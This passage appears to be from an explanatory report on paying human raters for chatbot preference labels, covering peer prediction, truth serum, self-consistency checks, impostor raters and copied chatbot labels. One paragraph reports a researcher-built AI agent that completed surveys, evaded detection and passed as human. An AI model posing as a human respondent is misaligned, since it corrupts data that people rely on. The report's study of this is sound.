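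Gold questions selected this way measure attention only on easy pairs. A rater could pass every test at a glance and still guess whenever a pair needed thought. The reward model may also have learned the bad habits of earlier raters. If those raters regularly favored longer answers, the model will be most confident about pairs in which one answer is much longer. New raters could then earn the bonus by picking the longer answer, unless the experts who filter the questions noticed the problem.

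Expert review works without preselected questions. A senior rater labels a sample of the same pairs, and pay depends on how often the two agree. Liu and colleagues give the probability of agreement on one pair as

P(agree) = ½ + 2η(p − ½)(p_e − ½)

Here p is the probability that a careful rater prefers answer A, p_e is the probability that the expert does, and η is the share of pairs the rater judges carefully instead of guessing. If p and p_e are both 0.9, a fully careful rater agrees with the expert 82% of the time and a coin-flipper 50% of the time, so they are easy to tell apart. If both are 0.6, the careful rater agrees only 52% of the time, and the expert would need to review about 2,500 labels to separate the two raters' agreement rates by two standard errors. If the expert tends to prefer the other answer, with p = 0.7 and p_e = 0.3, the careful rater agrees only 42% of the time and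 would earn more by flipping a coin.

Liu and colleagues also calculated how well the best possible test could do on real preference data, assuming the reviewer knew the true preference probabilities. For three of the four datasets, the reviewer would still need to check 100 to 500 labels to assess one rater reliably. A rater might produce 1,000 labels a week. A company that could afford to have experts check several hundred of them could hire the experts to do the labeling instead, although their work would also need checking. Expert review makes more sense when the developer wants raters to apply the expert's standard, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT, because disagreement with the expert is then an error by definition.

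### Paying raters to agree

Agreement pay rewards raters for matching each other, so it needs neither gold questions nor experts. For example, each rater might earn a 10-cent bonus if their label matches that of another rater chosen at random. This can work well when the question has a right answer, because raters who look carefully will tend to find the same one.

It works badly when people differ. If 70% of raters prefer poem A and 30% prefer poem B, someone who prefers B can expect

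- 10 × 0.3 = 3 cents for honestly choosing B
- 10 × 0.7 = 7 cents for choosing A

A rater in the minority loses 4 cents by answering honestly, while a rater who prefers A earns 7 cents for an honest answer. The incentive to switch grows as more people switch. Once half of the minority has switched, the recorded split is 85/15, and the remaining honest raters earn 1.5 cents instead of the 8.5 they could get by joining the majority. The score gap between the poems in the Bradley–Terry model has then doubled, from 0.85 to 1.73, so the reward model treats A as a much clearer favorite even though nobody's opinion has changed.

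Raters who are paid to agree with the majority can guess which answer is more popular without knowing the exact split, and their labels then record that guess about other people's taste. The minority may be right. Suppose 30% of raters test a computer program and find that it crashes, while the rest prefer it for its neat layout. Paying for agreement gives the 30% a reason not to report the bug, which creates a systematic error.

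Raters can save even more effort by not reading at all. If everyone always picks the longer answer, everyone earns the full 10 cents. Radanovic and Faltings consider it obvious that the best strategy under simple agreement pay is for all workers to give the same answer without doing the task. This pattern can persist because it is an equilibrium, meaning nobody can earn more by being the only one to change.

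### Peer prediction

Peer prediction is a family of payment rules that compare raters' answers and are designed to make honesty the most profitable choice. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced the method in 2005. It is based on the idea that a rater's opinion is evidence about what others think.

Suppose raters call single answers "good" or "bad", and 70% of all verdicts are "good". A rater who thinks a particular answer is bad might expect only 55% of other raters to call it "good". A rater who thinks it is good would then expect about 76% of them to call it "good". The rule of Miller and colleagues treats each verdict as a forecast of another rater's verdict. "Good" counts as a forecast that the other rater has a 76% chance of saying "good", and "bad" counts as a forecast of 55%. The rater's pay depends on how accurate this forecast turns out to be.

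The payment formula has to be a proper scoring rule, which is one that gives people the highest expected pay when the forecast matches what they believe. A common example, with a maximum of 10 cents, is

pay = 10 × (1 − (x − f)²)

where f is the forecast and x is 1 if the other rater says "good" and 0 if they say "bad". Someone who dislikes the answer expects 7.5 cents for saying so and 7.1 cents for pretending to like it. Honesty pays better, but only by a fraction of a cent.

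The rule also has two more fundamental problems. First, the developer must know all of these probabilities in advance, even though it hires raters to find out what people think. Second, raters earn more if they all call every answer good (9.4 cents each) than if they are all honest (8.0 cents on average). Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016) describe equilibria that reveal nothing about the items as a long-standing concern in the field in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*.

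Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, found a simple way to remove the reward for blind agreement. Their rule pays a rater for matching another person on the same item, then subtracts the matches one would expect between their answers to unrelated items:

pay = match on the same item − expected match on unrelated items

If everyone always says "good", their verdicts match every time, whether on the same item or on unrelated ones, so they earn nothing. Someone who says "good" at random 70% of the time also earns nothing on average, because their verdicts are no more likely to match on the same item than on different ones.

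The table applies this to a rater who thinks an answer is bad, when the bonus is 10 cents and 70% of all verdicts are "good". The verdict they should give to maximize their pay depends on how many other raters they expect to call this answer bad.

| Others expected to say "bad" | Agreement pay for "bad" | Agreement pay for "good" | After subtraction, "bad" | After subtraction, "good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
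| 30%, as for any answer | 3¢ | 7¢ | 0¢ | 0¢ |
| 45% | 4.5¢ | 5.5¢ | +1.5¢ | −1.5¢ |
| 20% | 2¢ | 8¢ | −1¢ | +1¢ |

In the top row, subtraction removes the 4-cent gain from giving the popular answer but doesn't reward honesty. In the middle row, simple agreement pay would still reward a lie, but subtraction makes honesty the better choice because the rater's own dislike is evidence that others are more likely than usual to dislike the answer. In the bottom row, subtraction pays the rater to say the opposite of what they think because they know their taste is unusual. For example, they may dislike chatty replies but have learned that most people enjoy them.

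The rule therefore works only if raters' tastes are similar enough that when one dislikes an answer, others are more likely to dislike it too. Dasgupta and Ghosh guarantee this by assuming that every item has a true answer, hidden from the developer, and that raters who make an effort identify it correctly more than half the time. Under these assumptions, they prove that working hard and reporting honestly is an equilibrium for all raters, and that no other equilibrium pays more. They also assume that raters don't know whose answers will determine their pay, which makes collusion harder.

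The expected reward for care can be much smaller than the full bonus. If careful raters are right with probability p, their expected pay per item, as a fraction of the full bonus, is 2(2p − 1)² times the share of good items times the share of bad ones. When p = 0.8 and half of the items are good, two careful raters match 68% of the time on the same item and 50% of the time on unrelated items, so each expects the difference, 0.18 of the full bonus. If judging an item carefully takes effort that a rater values at 2 cents, the full bonus must exceed about 11 cents to make that effort worthwhile. Some payments would be negative, so the developer would have to add a fixed amount to each one, which could replace ordinary base pay.

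Comparisons between two answers are harder to handle than verdicts of "good" or "bad". If the developer shows the answers in random order, raters will choose the first about half the time, so the subtraction takes away about 5 cents whichever answer a rater chooses. With the 70/30 split between the poems, a minority rater who knows the split expects to lose 2 cents by answering honestly and gain 2 cents by choosing the more popular poem. Subtraction stops people from always clicking on the first answer, but not from guessing which answer is more popular.

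In *Carrot and Stick*, Chen, Feng and Yu (2024) designed a payment rule for comparisons that uses three raters and three answers. Suppose Ana compares answers A and B, Ben compares C and B, and Cara compares C and A. If Ana says A is better than B, she earns a bonus if Ben prefers C to B and pays a penalty if Cara prefers C to A. Her opinion is evidence that A is strong and B is weak, so she should expect C to beat B more often than it beats A. Chen and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium under this rule. Among equilibria in which all raters use the same strategy, it pays the most, tied only with the one in which they all report the opposite of what they think.

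The proof assumes that raters have similar tastes and that, before Ana compares the answers, she has no reason to think one will be more popular. The second assumption seems unrealistic for chatbots, because experienced raters know that many people like friendly openings and clear headings. A rater who finds these irritating could still earn more by pretending to like them. Chen and colleagues consider similar tastes a reasonable assumption for the quality of language model outputs, but less so for political opinions. In their example of phone buyers, someone who wants the newest technology might have a reason to lie if their pay depended on two people who care more about price and ease of use.

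The researchers tested the rule on existing data in which 249 people had ranked ten kinds of sushi. To fit their assumptions, they chose women aged 30 to 49 who had mostly grown up in the same parts of Japan and had spent more than five minutes on their rankings. The rule would have given over 75% of them a positive payment for their real preferences, compared with about half if everyone had answered at random. Further tests with more varied groups gave similar results. But the researchers only calculated what the rule would have paid, so nobody had a chance to lie for money.

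Even a rule that gives honest raters the highest average score may fail to reward honesty once the developer turns scores into pay. In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) note that the usual guarantees assume each extra point is worth the same to a rater. If the developer gives a bonus to everyone who scores above a threshold, a rater just below it may do better by gambling on an unlikely match than by maximizing their average score. They found that no existing rule naturally avoids this problem without strong assumptions, and designed a new one for questions with two possible answers.

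Researchers disagree about how useful these methods are for RLHF. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) presents them as ways to get truthful opinions that can't be checked against anything. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction to score AI models' answers. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes payments for truthful feedback as often impractical and proposes a training method that makes lying less useful without payments.

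### Asking raters what others will say

The psychologist Dražen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum in 2004. Each rater gives their own answer and also predicts what share of raters will choose each option. They earn points for accurate predictions, and for choosing an answer that turns out to be more common than raters predicted. The points for an answer are

ln(actual share / average predicted share)

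where the average is a geometric mean. Unlike the original peer prediction rule, this doesn't require the developer to know in advance how opinions are related.

Suppose raters who prefer poem A predict that 20% of people will choose poem B, while those who prefer B predict 40%. If 70% of raters prefer A, the geometric average of the predictions for B is about 25%. The actual share is 30%, so B is more common than predicted. Raters who chose B earn 0.20 points, and those who chose A lose 0.05. A rater who prefers B therefore does better by answering honestly, whereas paying for agreement would have rewarded them for falsely choosing A.

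The raters who prefer A would also have earned more by choosing B in this case, but they couldn't have known that. Prelec's theorem is about what raters can expect before they see the results. If they all start with the same general beliefs and treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's, each should expect their true answer to be the more surprisingly common one. If everyone already knows that the split is 70/30, the rule gives raters no incentive to answer truthfully, because the predictions match the actual shares and both answers earn ln 1 = 0.

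The theorem also requires a very large number of raters for each item, as Dasgupta and Ghosh point out, but developers often buy only a few labels per comparison. A later version works with small groups, but raters can then all earn the maximum payment by giving the same answer without evaluating the item.

Shaw, Horton and Chen tested the truth serum in 2011 as one of 14 social and financial schemes for motivating Mechanical Turk workers, who were asked to analyze the content of a website. Workers were more accurate under schemes that combined money with a reason to think about how others would answer, including the truth serum. The bonus was only 3 cents, so the improvement may have come more from considering other people's points of view than from the scoring formula.

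*Comparing Person- and Process-centric Strategies for Obtaining Quality Data* (Mitra, Hutto and Gilbert, 2015) describes a larger experiment, which collected 68,000 judgments on Mechanical Turk. Workers estimated how many people were in a picture, rated how positive or negative tweets were, picked the odd word out of a list, or judged whether a tweet was credible. For the first three tasks, some workers had to pass a reading test, some had to complete training in the task, and some had to do both. In each of these groups, half the workers could double their pay by matching the most common answer given by 39 others.

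Mitra and colleagues found that the reading test and the training improved the work, both when they measured quality by agreement with the crowd and when they measured it by agreement with an expert answer. The bonus helped only workers who had received neither the test nor the training. A test or training session also has to be paid for only once per worker, while the truth serum requires an extra prediction for every item.

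The researchers tried the truth serum only on the credibility task, which was the most subjective. They told one group of workers that "surprisingly common" answers would improve their chance of a bonus. Another group could earn a bonus for matching the majority, a third competed to give the most convincing answer, and a fourth chose the best of the third group's answers. Workers offered the majority bonus agreed with the crowd most often, and those offered the truth serum agreed least often. When the researchers compared the answers with those of three librarians, they found no significant difference between the groups.

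Mitra and colleagues conclude that screening and training work better than the truth serum, but they screened and trained all four groups in the credibility task, so that task compared only what came afterward. The majority bonus paid people for exactly what the agreement measure counted, so its success on that measure shows that people will give the majority answer for money, not that their answers were better. The groups did not differ when their answers were compared with the librarians'. That result is more useful, and it suggests that the choice of bonus makes little difference once workers understand the task.

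### Checking raters against themselves

Liu and colleagues propose a check that doesn't penalize unusual tastes. The developer shows the same rater some pairs twice, with other work in between, and pays more if the rater's two answers match. A person who prefers poem B can choose it both times and earn the full bonus, even if the other raters disagree.

They call this self-consistency monitoring, and give the probability that the two labels match as

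P(same answer) = ½ + η(1 − δ)/2

The parameter δ allows for careful raters sometimes changing their minds. If δ is 0.02, a fully careful rater matches their earlier answer 99% of the time, a rater who guesses on a fifth of the pairs matches 89% of the time, and a rater who flips a coin for every pair matches 50% of the time. With about 50 repeated pairs, the match rates of the first two raters differ by roughly two standard errors. In simulations based on real preference datasets, the method usually needed fewer checks than expert review to identify careless raters, especially when opinion was evenly divided.

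The advantage may be smaller in practice. The formula uses the same δ for every pair, but an honest rater is probably more likely to change their mind about two answers they like equally. A rater may also remember a distinctive pair and repeat their earlier choice without reading it again.

Liu and colleagues then ask how the developer should base pay on these checks. They use a principal-agent model, in which one party (the principal) hires another (the agent) whose effort it can't see. Here the developer offers a contract, and the rater decides how careful to be. The rater weighs the pay against the effort, and the developer weighs the value of better labels against their price. Ideally, the developer would see η directly and pay for exactly the care it wanted. Liu and colleagues measure how much worse off the developer is when it sees only the results of n checks.

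| Contract | Payment | Loss compared with the ideal | Loss left after going from 100 to 400 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | Base pay, plus a fixed bonus if enough repeated answers match | Shrinks like 1/√(n log n) | 44% |
| Linear | Rises steadily with the share of repeated answers that match | Shrinks like 1/n | 25% |

Doubling the number of checks halves the loss under a linear contract. Under a binary contract, the developer would need to go from 100 checks to about 320 to halve it. Liu and colleagues prove that no contract can reduce the loss faster than 1/n, where n is the number of checks. A different contract might still do better by a constant factor. These rates also describe what happens as the number of checks grows large, so they don't prove that a linear contract is better when there are only ten.

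The loss comes mainly from risk. Most people would rather have $10 for certain than an even chance of $20 or nothing, so a developer that makes pay uncertain has to offer more on average. Under a linear contract, luck affects a rater's pay less as the number of checks grows. Under a binary contract, a rater comfortably above the threshold can save effort by being slightly less careful, and will do so until they are close enough to worry about failing. More checks let the rater move closer to the threshold, so some risk of losing the whole bonus remains. If raters cared only about their average pay and the developer could set payments as high or low as it liked, a single check would be enough.

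Earlier theoretical work by Frick and colleagues was much more favorable to pass-or-fail bonuses. They found that the loss shrinks exponentially when a worker can choose only from a fixed list of effort levels, such as "careful" and "careless". A pass mark can separate two distinct levels very reliably. But a rater can read slightly less closely without becoming careless, and Liu and colleagues show that this flexibility makes pass-or-fail bonuses less efficient. In their work on gold questions, Liu, Cai and colleagues prove that the slower rate applies to a much wider range of pass-or-fail tests.

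Better checks help under either contract. If an expert and a rater have different tastes, the developer learns little about the rater's care from each check, so it needs more checks and the rater faces more risk. In the simulations, paying for self-consistency therefore usually left the developer better off than paying for agreement with an expert. They used preference probabilities from real datasets but assumed how much raters value money and dislike effort. Liu and colleagues did not pay anyone under these contracts, so the results don't show how people would respond.

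In the model, a rater either judges a pair carefully or flips a coin, but a real rater might always pick the longer answer. Their choices on repeated pairs would then always match, so they would earn the full bonus under either contract without reading the answers. Repeating more pairs would only make the developer more confident in them. Reversing the order of the answers the second time would catch raters who always click on the first one, but not those who choose by length. To catch those, the developer could add gold questions in which the shorter answer is clearly better.

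## Does payment make answers less honest?

A rater who always picks the longer answer is saving effort rather than lying, but some paid workers do lie about who they are, who did the work, or what they think. Payment encourages people to lie about who they are, because a false claim may be the only way to get the job, and it tempts them to hand in a chatbot's work as their own. Its effect on the opinions they report depends on what the money rewards. In some experiments, people answered more honestly when researchers paid them to be right.

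### Pretending to qualify

Developers often want a particular kind of rater, such as nurses to judge medical answers, and the easiest way to find them online is to ask people whether they qualify. In four studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, Chandler and Paolacci (2017, *Lie for a Dime*) found that a substantial number of people lied about their demographics or the products they owned to get into a study. Some lied when the study listed its requirements. Others worked out the requirements after failing to get in once, or from similar studies they had taken.

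When a developer wants to hire from a rare group, impostors can outnumber real members even if nearly everyone is honest. Suppose 1,000 people apply to judge medical answers. Twenty are nurses, and 5% of the other 980 falsely claim to be. The developer hires 20 nurses and 49 impostors, so 71% of the people it hires as nurses are impostors, even though 95% of applicants told the truth. As in the earlier example of a pool with 30% specialists, these judges could then prefer the less accurate answer overall. If half the applicants had been nurses, the same rate of lying would have put only 25 impostors in a pool of 525 and done little damage.

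A randomized experiment tested whether money causes such lies. One of the researchers describes it in *Payment, Lying, and Research Eligibility*, a post for Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania. The researchers asked people whether they had recently had a flu shot. In the control group, 52.2% said yes, according to Lab Manager's *When Research Participation Pays, Some People Lie*. The researchers told other groups that taking part paid $5, $10 or $20, but only for people who had recently had a shot, or only for those who hadn't.

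| Payment | Reported a shot when they needed one to qualify | Implied share of unqualified people who lied | Reported a shot when having one disqualified them | Implied share of unqualified people who lied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 63.1% | 23% | 46.5% | 11% |
| $10 | 62.8% | 22% | 41.8% | 20% |
| $20 | 62.1% | 21% | 46.7% | 11% |

The share of liars in each group comes from comparing that group with the control group. For example, 47.8% of the control group reported no recent shot. If the offer of $5 leads another 10.9% of the group to report one, then about 23% of those who didn't qualify (10.9 / 47.8) must have lied.

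People did not lie more when they were offered more money, so a developer can't expect to get rid of impostors by paying less, at least within this range of payments. But the lie was small and unlikely to be checked. Fewer people might be willing to pose as a nurse for weeks, though those who did would also have more to gain.

Chandler and Paolacci's results suggest some precautions. A developer can ask about occupation alongside other questions before revealing which occupation it wants, and can stop rejected applicants from reapplying with a different answer. It can also test applicants' medical knowledge, but a test won't work for characteristics such as age or country, which involve no special skill.

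Some people get around these questions by using somebody else's account. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes an investigation by the psychologist Leib Litman, who found social networks where people swapped advice on getting into paid surveys. On Facebook, people were buying and selling Mechanical Turk worker IDs. Litman says many apparent bots were people in other countries who spoke little English and wanted the money.

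Others disguise their location by connecting through a virtual private server, a rented computer whose address appears in place of their own. *The shape of and solutions to the MTurk quality crisis* (2020) examined 38 studies and found that this fraud had recently increased, though it was not new. These respondents gave particularly poor data, which could hide the effects researchers were looking for.

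This evidence comes from academic surveys, but an established account on a labeling platform is also valuable because it gives access to paid work. If its owner rents it out, the developer's records of the rater's country, languages and test results describe the wrong person. Even a careful new user may be unable to tell which of two English replies sounds rude.

### Handing in a chatbot's work

A real nurse with a real account can still have a chatbot do the work. Crowdworkers began doing this soon after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. About six months later, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 to summarize a medical paper's abstract in about 100 words (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). They estimated the task would take four minutes, or $15 an hour. Someone who pasted it into ChatGPT and had a summary in one minute could earn $60 an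 hour.

To estimate how many workers used ChatGPT to write their summaries, the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish ChatGPT's summaries from those people had written for an earlier study. It classified 97–99% of test examples correctly. They then applied it to 46 new summaries by 44 workers. It rated 21 of the summaries (46%) as more likely than not to be ChatGPT's work, and 15 (33%) as at least 98% likely to be.

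The researchers also recorded what workers typed and pasted. At the stricter setting, the classifier flagged none of the five summaries typed without any pasting, and ten of the 13 pasted summaries that shared little text with the original abstract. These checks support the estimate, but the sample was small, and the 95% confidence interval for the lower figure runs from 20% to 45%. Summarizing is also tedious for people and easy for chatbots. The result is weak evidence of how common the practice is now, or how common it ever was in preference labeling.

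Since then, AI agents have become able to complete a whole survey on their own. Westwood (2025) built one and described it in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*. The agent evaded detection, and its answers were indistinguishable from a person's, according to the Association for Psychological Science. Westwood concluded that researchers can no longer assume that a coherent answer came from a human.

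Building an agent that can pass as human doesn't show how many people use one. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) replied that Westwood and the papers that followed had overstated their case and conflated distinct risks. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* covers a study that found they weren't yet. Two of the study's authors work for Prolific, which supplies paid survey participants, and a third used to advise it. Prolific would benefit if researchers believed its participants were human. But Natalia Pinzón, who studies fraud in online surveys and took no part in the work, called the analysis rigorous. She also pointed out that the wider problem includes people who give fraudulent answers, sometimes with a language model's help.

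A search for automated survey-takers can easily miss people who use chatbots to help them answer. They may have a real account, move the mouse like anyone else and ask a chatbot only about the difficult questions. Preference labels are even harder to check than summaries because a label is a single click, with no prose for a classifier to examine, and a rater can read the chatbot's advice on a phone without pasting anything. A developer could require written explanations and examine those, but an honest rater might also use a chatbot to tidy up their English.

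### When human labels copy a model

A rater who copies a chatbot's choice gives the developer the chatbot's judgment instead of their own. If raters copy a share s of their labels, then

P(label favors A) = (1 − s)p + sm

where p is the probability that a person's own judgment favors answer A and m is the probability that the chatbot's does. Suppose 40% of people prefer birthday poem A, but the chatbot always chooses it. If a third of the labels are copies, poem A wins ⅔ × 0.4 + ⅓ = 60% of comparisons. The reward model then learns the opposite of what most people prefer. In this example, copying just one label in six is enough to produce a tie.

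Copying answers from a chatbot introduces a systematic error, and hiring more raters won't remove it if they use the same chatbot or chatbots with similar preferences. Veselovsky and colleagues took their classifier's high accuracy as a sign that ChatGPT's summaries lacked diversity. If ChatGPT's preferences are equally uniform, copying will also remove real disagreement from the labels.

Copying a chatbot's answer can make a label more accurate. A chatbot may correctly say that antibiotics don't cure colds when the rater doesn't know this. But the developer could have asked the chatbot directly, probably for much less money, as Veselovsky and colleagues point out. The developer would then also have known where the label came from, and could have given it less weight on matters of taste.

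Secret copying is especially harmful when a developer uses human labels to check an AI judge. If the judge really agrees with people on 70% of pairs, but raters copied 40% of their labels from it, the measured agreement is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 100% = 82%. The developer may then trust the judge with more of the labeling because copying inflated the measured agreement.

Quality bonuses can make copying from a chatbot more attractive. Raters who consult the same chatbot will often agree with each other, so they do well when pay depends on agreement. A chatbot that gives stable answers also helps raters repeat their earlier choices when they see the same pair again, and a good one will get most gold questions right. These checks can catch raters who guess, but raters who copy may look like the best workers on the project.

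### Lies that nobody can check

A developer can sometimes verify a rater's job or location, but not which poem the rater liked. Economists study reports that can't be checked by having people roll a die in private and paying them more for reporting higher numbers. The researchers never learn whether a particular person lied, but they can tell whether a group reported more high numbers than chance would produce.

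*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 studies in which people reported the result of a die roll, coin flip or similar method and were paid according to what they reported. The studies covered 44,390 people in 47 countries, including students, bankers and nuns. On a scale where 0 is the average for an honest group and 1 means that everyone claimed the highest payment, the average was 0.234, so people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. If reports paid between nothing and $1, an honest group would average 50 cents each, and the people in these studies would average about 62 cents.

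The size of the reward made almost no difference, much as in the flu-shot experiment. The most people could gain by misreporting ranged from a few cents to $50, and each additional dollar changed the score by 0.005 or less. People also didn't learn to lie with practice, as those who reported repeatedly tended to claim less. Many of those who lied apparently claimed less than the maximum, since people also reported the second-highest number on a die more often than chance would predict.

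To find out why people held back from lying, Abeler and colleagues ran new experiments with more than 1,600 participants, who drew a high or low payment at random and reported which they had drawn. When the researchers raised the chance of drawing the high payment from 10% to 60%, which made a high report more believable, the share of people who lied to get it rose by almost 30 percentage points. People lied less when a computer recorded their draw, because the researchers could then check it. Abeler and colleagues conclude that people want both to be honest and to look honest.

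Looking honest probably matters less to a rater, because a false claim to prefer poem B is always believable. The wish to be honest should still keep many people from lying. In the earlier example of the two poems, honesty cost a rater 4 cents under agreement pay. The dice experiments suggest that many raters would accept that loss, at least if they think of guessing the popular answer as lying.

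But online workers may be less honest than the experiments suggest. Abeler and colleagues left out studies in which people could choose whether to take part after learning the rules. Workers on an open platform can choose their jobs, so the people most willing to lie may end up in the jobs where lying pays best.

### Paying people to be right

Payment can make people more honest if it rewards honesty. *You Cannot be Serious* (Prior, Sood and Khanna, 2015) tested this with factual questions that Americans often answer in ways that favor their own party. Surveys in 2004 and 2008 asked nationally representative samples about facts such as the unemployment rate and the federal debt. George W. Bush, a Republican, was president, so Republicans had a reason to make the economy look good and Democrats had a reason to make it look bad. The researchers offered some people, chosen at random, $1 or $2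 for each correct answer.

| Answers from supporters of either party | No payment for accuracy | Payment for correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes that favored their own party | 39.6% | 34.8% |
| Correct | 32.3% | 36.5% |
| Mistakes that favored the other party | 28.1% | 28.7% |
| Partisan bias (difference between the two kinds of mistake) | 11.5 points | 6.1 points |

Prior and colleagues found that paying people for correct answers cut partisan bias almost in half. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) also paid people for correct answers in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, and Prior and colleagues describe those results as broadly consistent with their own.

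Part of the partisan gap in ordinary surveys therefore comes from what people choose to report rather than from firm beliefs. Some respondents may know the right answer but prefer to give one that favors their party. Others may not know, and guess in their party's favor because a more careful guess would take effort. Payment reduced the bias only among people who knew a fair amount about politics, presumably because they had better information.

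In 2008, the researchers also asked some people to be accurate without offering them money for it. An on-screen message said that the questions had right and wrong answers, that accuracy was important for the research, and that people would see their scores at the end. The bias was 9.9 points with no message or payment, 3.8 points with the $2 payment and 3.4 points with the message. Both reductions have standard errors of more than 3 points, so the estimates are too imprecise to show that the message worked better than money. But the message cost nothing, and a developer could add something similar to its instructions to raters.

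The wording of the questions may have mattered too. For half of the people in the 2008 survey, each question mentioned President Bush. The payment and the message together had about half as much effect in this group as in the other half, although that difference could easily be chance. Raters who compare two answers about a president's economic record may find it similarly hard to put their loyalties aside.

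A developer that wants raters to judge political facts could pay a bonus for correct answers to gold questions based on official statistics. On a question such as whether taxes should be higher, a bonus would teach raters to guess the developer's politics. The form of the reward also matters in other settings. When companies offer people something in return for a review, the reviews can become more positive.

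### Too little at stake, or too much

Raters can report their opinions sincerely and still mislead the developer, because they may not know what they would prefer if they needed the answer. Economists use the term hypothetical bias for the gap between what people say they would choose and what they choose when the choice has real consequences. Someone might say in a survey that they would pay $50 for a water filter, then refuse to buy it at that price. They may have been sincere in the survey, but they didn't have to spend the money, so they had no reason to think about what else they could do with it.

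Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot for help writing to a landlord who has kept their deposit. Answer A is a warm, polished letter. Answer B is blunt, but states the amount and gives a deadline. A contractor who will never send either letter may prefer A because it is nicer to read, while the tenant, who needs the money, may prefer B. The contractor might read both letters closely and give an honest opinion, so paying for more effort or honesty wouldn't necessarily help.

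Shapira and colleagues suspect that people favor sycophantic answers less when they judge responses to other people's prompts. If they are right, a contractor's lack of a stake in the answer can also be an advantage. For each kind of question, a developer has to decide whether the user's knowledge of what they need matters more than the contractor's detachment.

Hypothetical bias arises when people's choices have no consequences for them, whether or not they are paid. An unpaid volunteer who judges answers to strangers' prompts has as little at stake as a contractor doing the same work, whereas someone paid to rate answers to their own real questions still has to use those answers. Economists often reduce the bias by picking one of a participant's choices at random and carrying it out, so any choice might take effect. A developer could similarly pay people to bring their own tasks and let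 them keep only the answer they prefer.

Other raters care too much about the result. A person who finds chatbots overcautious might vote against every answer that contains a warning, even one about mixing bleach and ammonia, hoping to change the model's general behavior. Such raters don't need to be paid to do this. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) analyzes how they might exaggerate when a developer asks for the probability that one answer is better than another and averages the replies.

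Suppose four raters say answer A has a 40% chance of being better than answer B, and a fifth believes the chance is 70%. If the fifth rater answers honestly, the average is 46%. If the fifth rater says 100% instead, the average rises to 52%, and A becomes the favorite. A simple choice between A and B leaves less room for exaggeration, because a rater who prefers A can only choose it. But many developers also ask how much better one answer is, and raters can exaggerate that.

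Hao and Duan propose a remedy that doesn't involve money. The developer gives each rater a weight, waits to learn which answer customers preferred, and then updates the weight:

new weight = old weight × (1 − α × (report − outcome)²)

The outcome is 1 if customers preferred A and 0 if they preferred B, and α controls how severely the developer punishes mistakes. If a round has several pairs, the formula uses the average squared error. Peer prediction uses the same kind of scoring rule, but here the reward is influence rather than money. A rater who believes there is a 70% chance that A is better expects a squared error of 0.21 if they report 70% and 0.30 if they report 100%. With α = 0.5, reporting 100% for ten rounds would leave their expected weight about 40% lower than reporting honestly.

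They prove that raters who want to maximize their total weight should be honest under this rule. They also find that the developer's average extra error per round, compared with listening only to the best rater from the start, shrinks toward zero as the number of rounds grows. It does not shrink if the developer uses a plain average or the median, even though the median is often a good defense against exaggeration. Simulations with randomly generated preferences showed the same pattern, but no real raters took part.

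The method depends on the developer eventually learning which answer customers preferred. If the developer can learn this for every pair, it has less need for raters. The proof also assumes that raters value influence for its own sake. Someone who wants a chatbot to favor one political party might judge a thousand recipes honestly to build up their weight, then lie about a few political questions, where the added weight would give their answers more influence. In the last round, they would lose nothing by lying, because they would no longer need the weight.

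## Does payment change who takes part?

Ho and colleagues recruited workers for their image-matching experiment before assigning them to different rates of pay. A developer hiring raters normally announces the pay first, and people then decide whether to apply. Even if everyone it hires works carefully and answers honestly, their labels can mislead the developer if the people who turned down the offer would have given different ones.

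Survey researchers have the same problem and have studied it for decades. They take a list of people they want to hear from, offer money to a random subset, and see who replies.

### Money matters most to the uninterested

People answer surveys for many reasons. When researchers asked 140 members of a German survey panel why they took part, 31% gave altruistic reasons, 38% cited something about the survey, such as an interesting topic, and 30% gave personal reasons, such as having promised. *Paying Respondents for Survey Participation* (Singer and Kulka, 2002) describes this study and a theory of how such motives combine.

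*Leverage-Saliency Theory of Survey Participation* (Groves, Singer and Corning, 2000) proposes that every feature of a request, such as its topic, sponsor or payment, can make a person more or less likely to take part. A feature's leverage is how much it matters to that person, and its salience is how prominent it is when they get the request. Suppose a city offers residents $5 to answer a survey about its parks. Someone who plants flowers there every weekend will probably answer without the money, so the offer makes little difference. A neighbor who never visits the parks may have no reason to reply except the money.

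If the theory is right, payment should raise response rates most among people with the least interest. Groves and colleagues found that payment had a significantly larger effect on people who were less involved in their communities, who otherwise tended not to respond, than on people who were very involved. An unpaid survey would have made the population look more public-spirited than it was. In another study that Singer and Kulka describe, $5 in the envelope seemed to keep less satisfied parents in a survey run by their children's schools. Payment did not drive away the interested or altruistic people in these studies.

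Enthusiasts may rate a chatbot's answers for free, but someone who uses it twice a year to draft a complaint needs an incentive. Paying for ratings could bring in more of these occasional users and so make the raters more typical of its users. Payment would be less useful if the developer wanted opinions on a feature that only enthusiasts understand.

### Paying before or after

Survey researchers distinguish prepaid incentives, which people receive with the invitation and keep whether or not they reply, from promised incentives, which they get only for taking part. In a review of 38 mail surveys, prepaid money raised response rates by an average of 19 percentage points, although the average payment was only $1.38 in 1989 dollars. Promised payments had no significant effect. In telephone and face-to-face surveys, each dollar raised the response rate by about a third of a percentage point,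 and prepaid money did better than promised money in the four studies that compared them directly.

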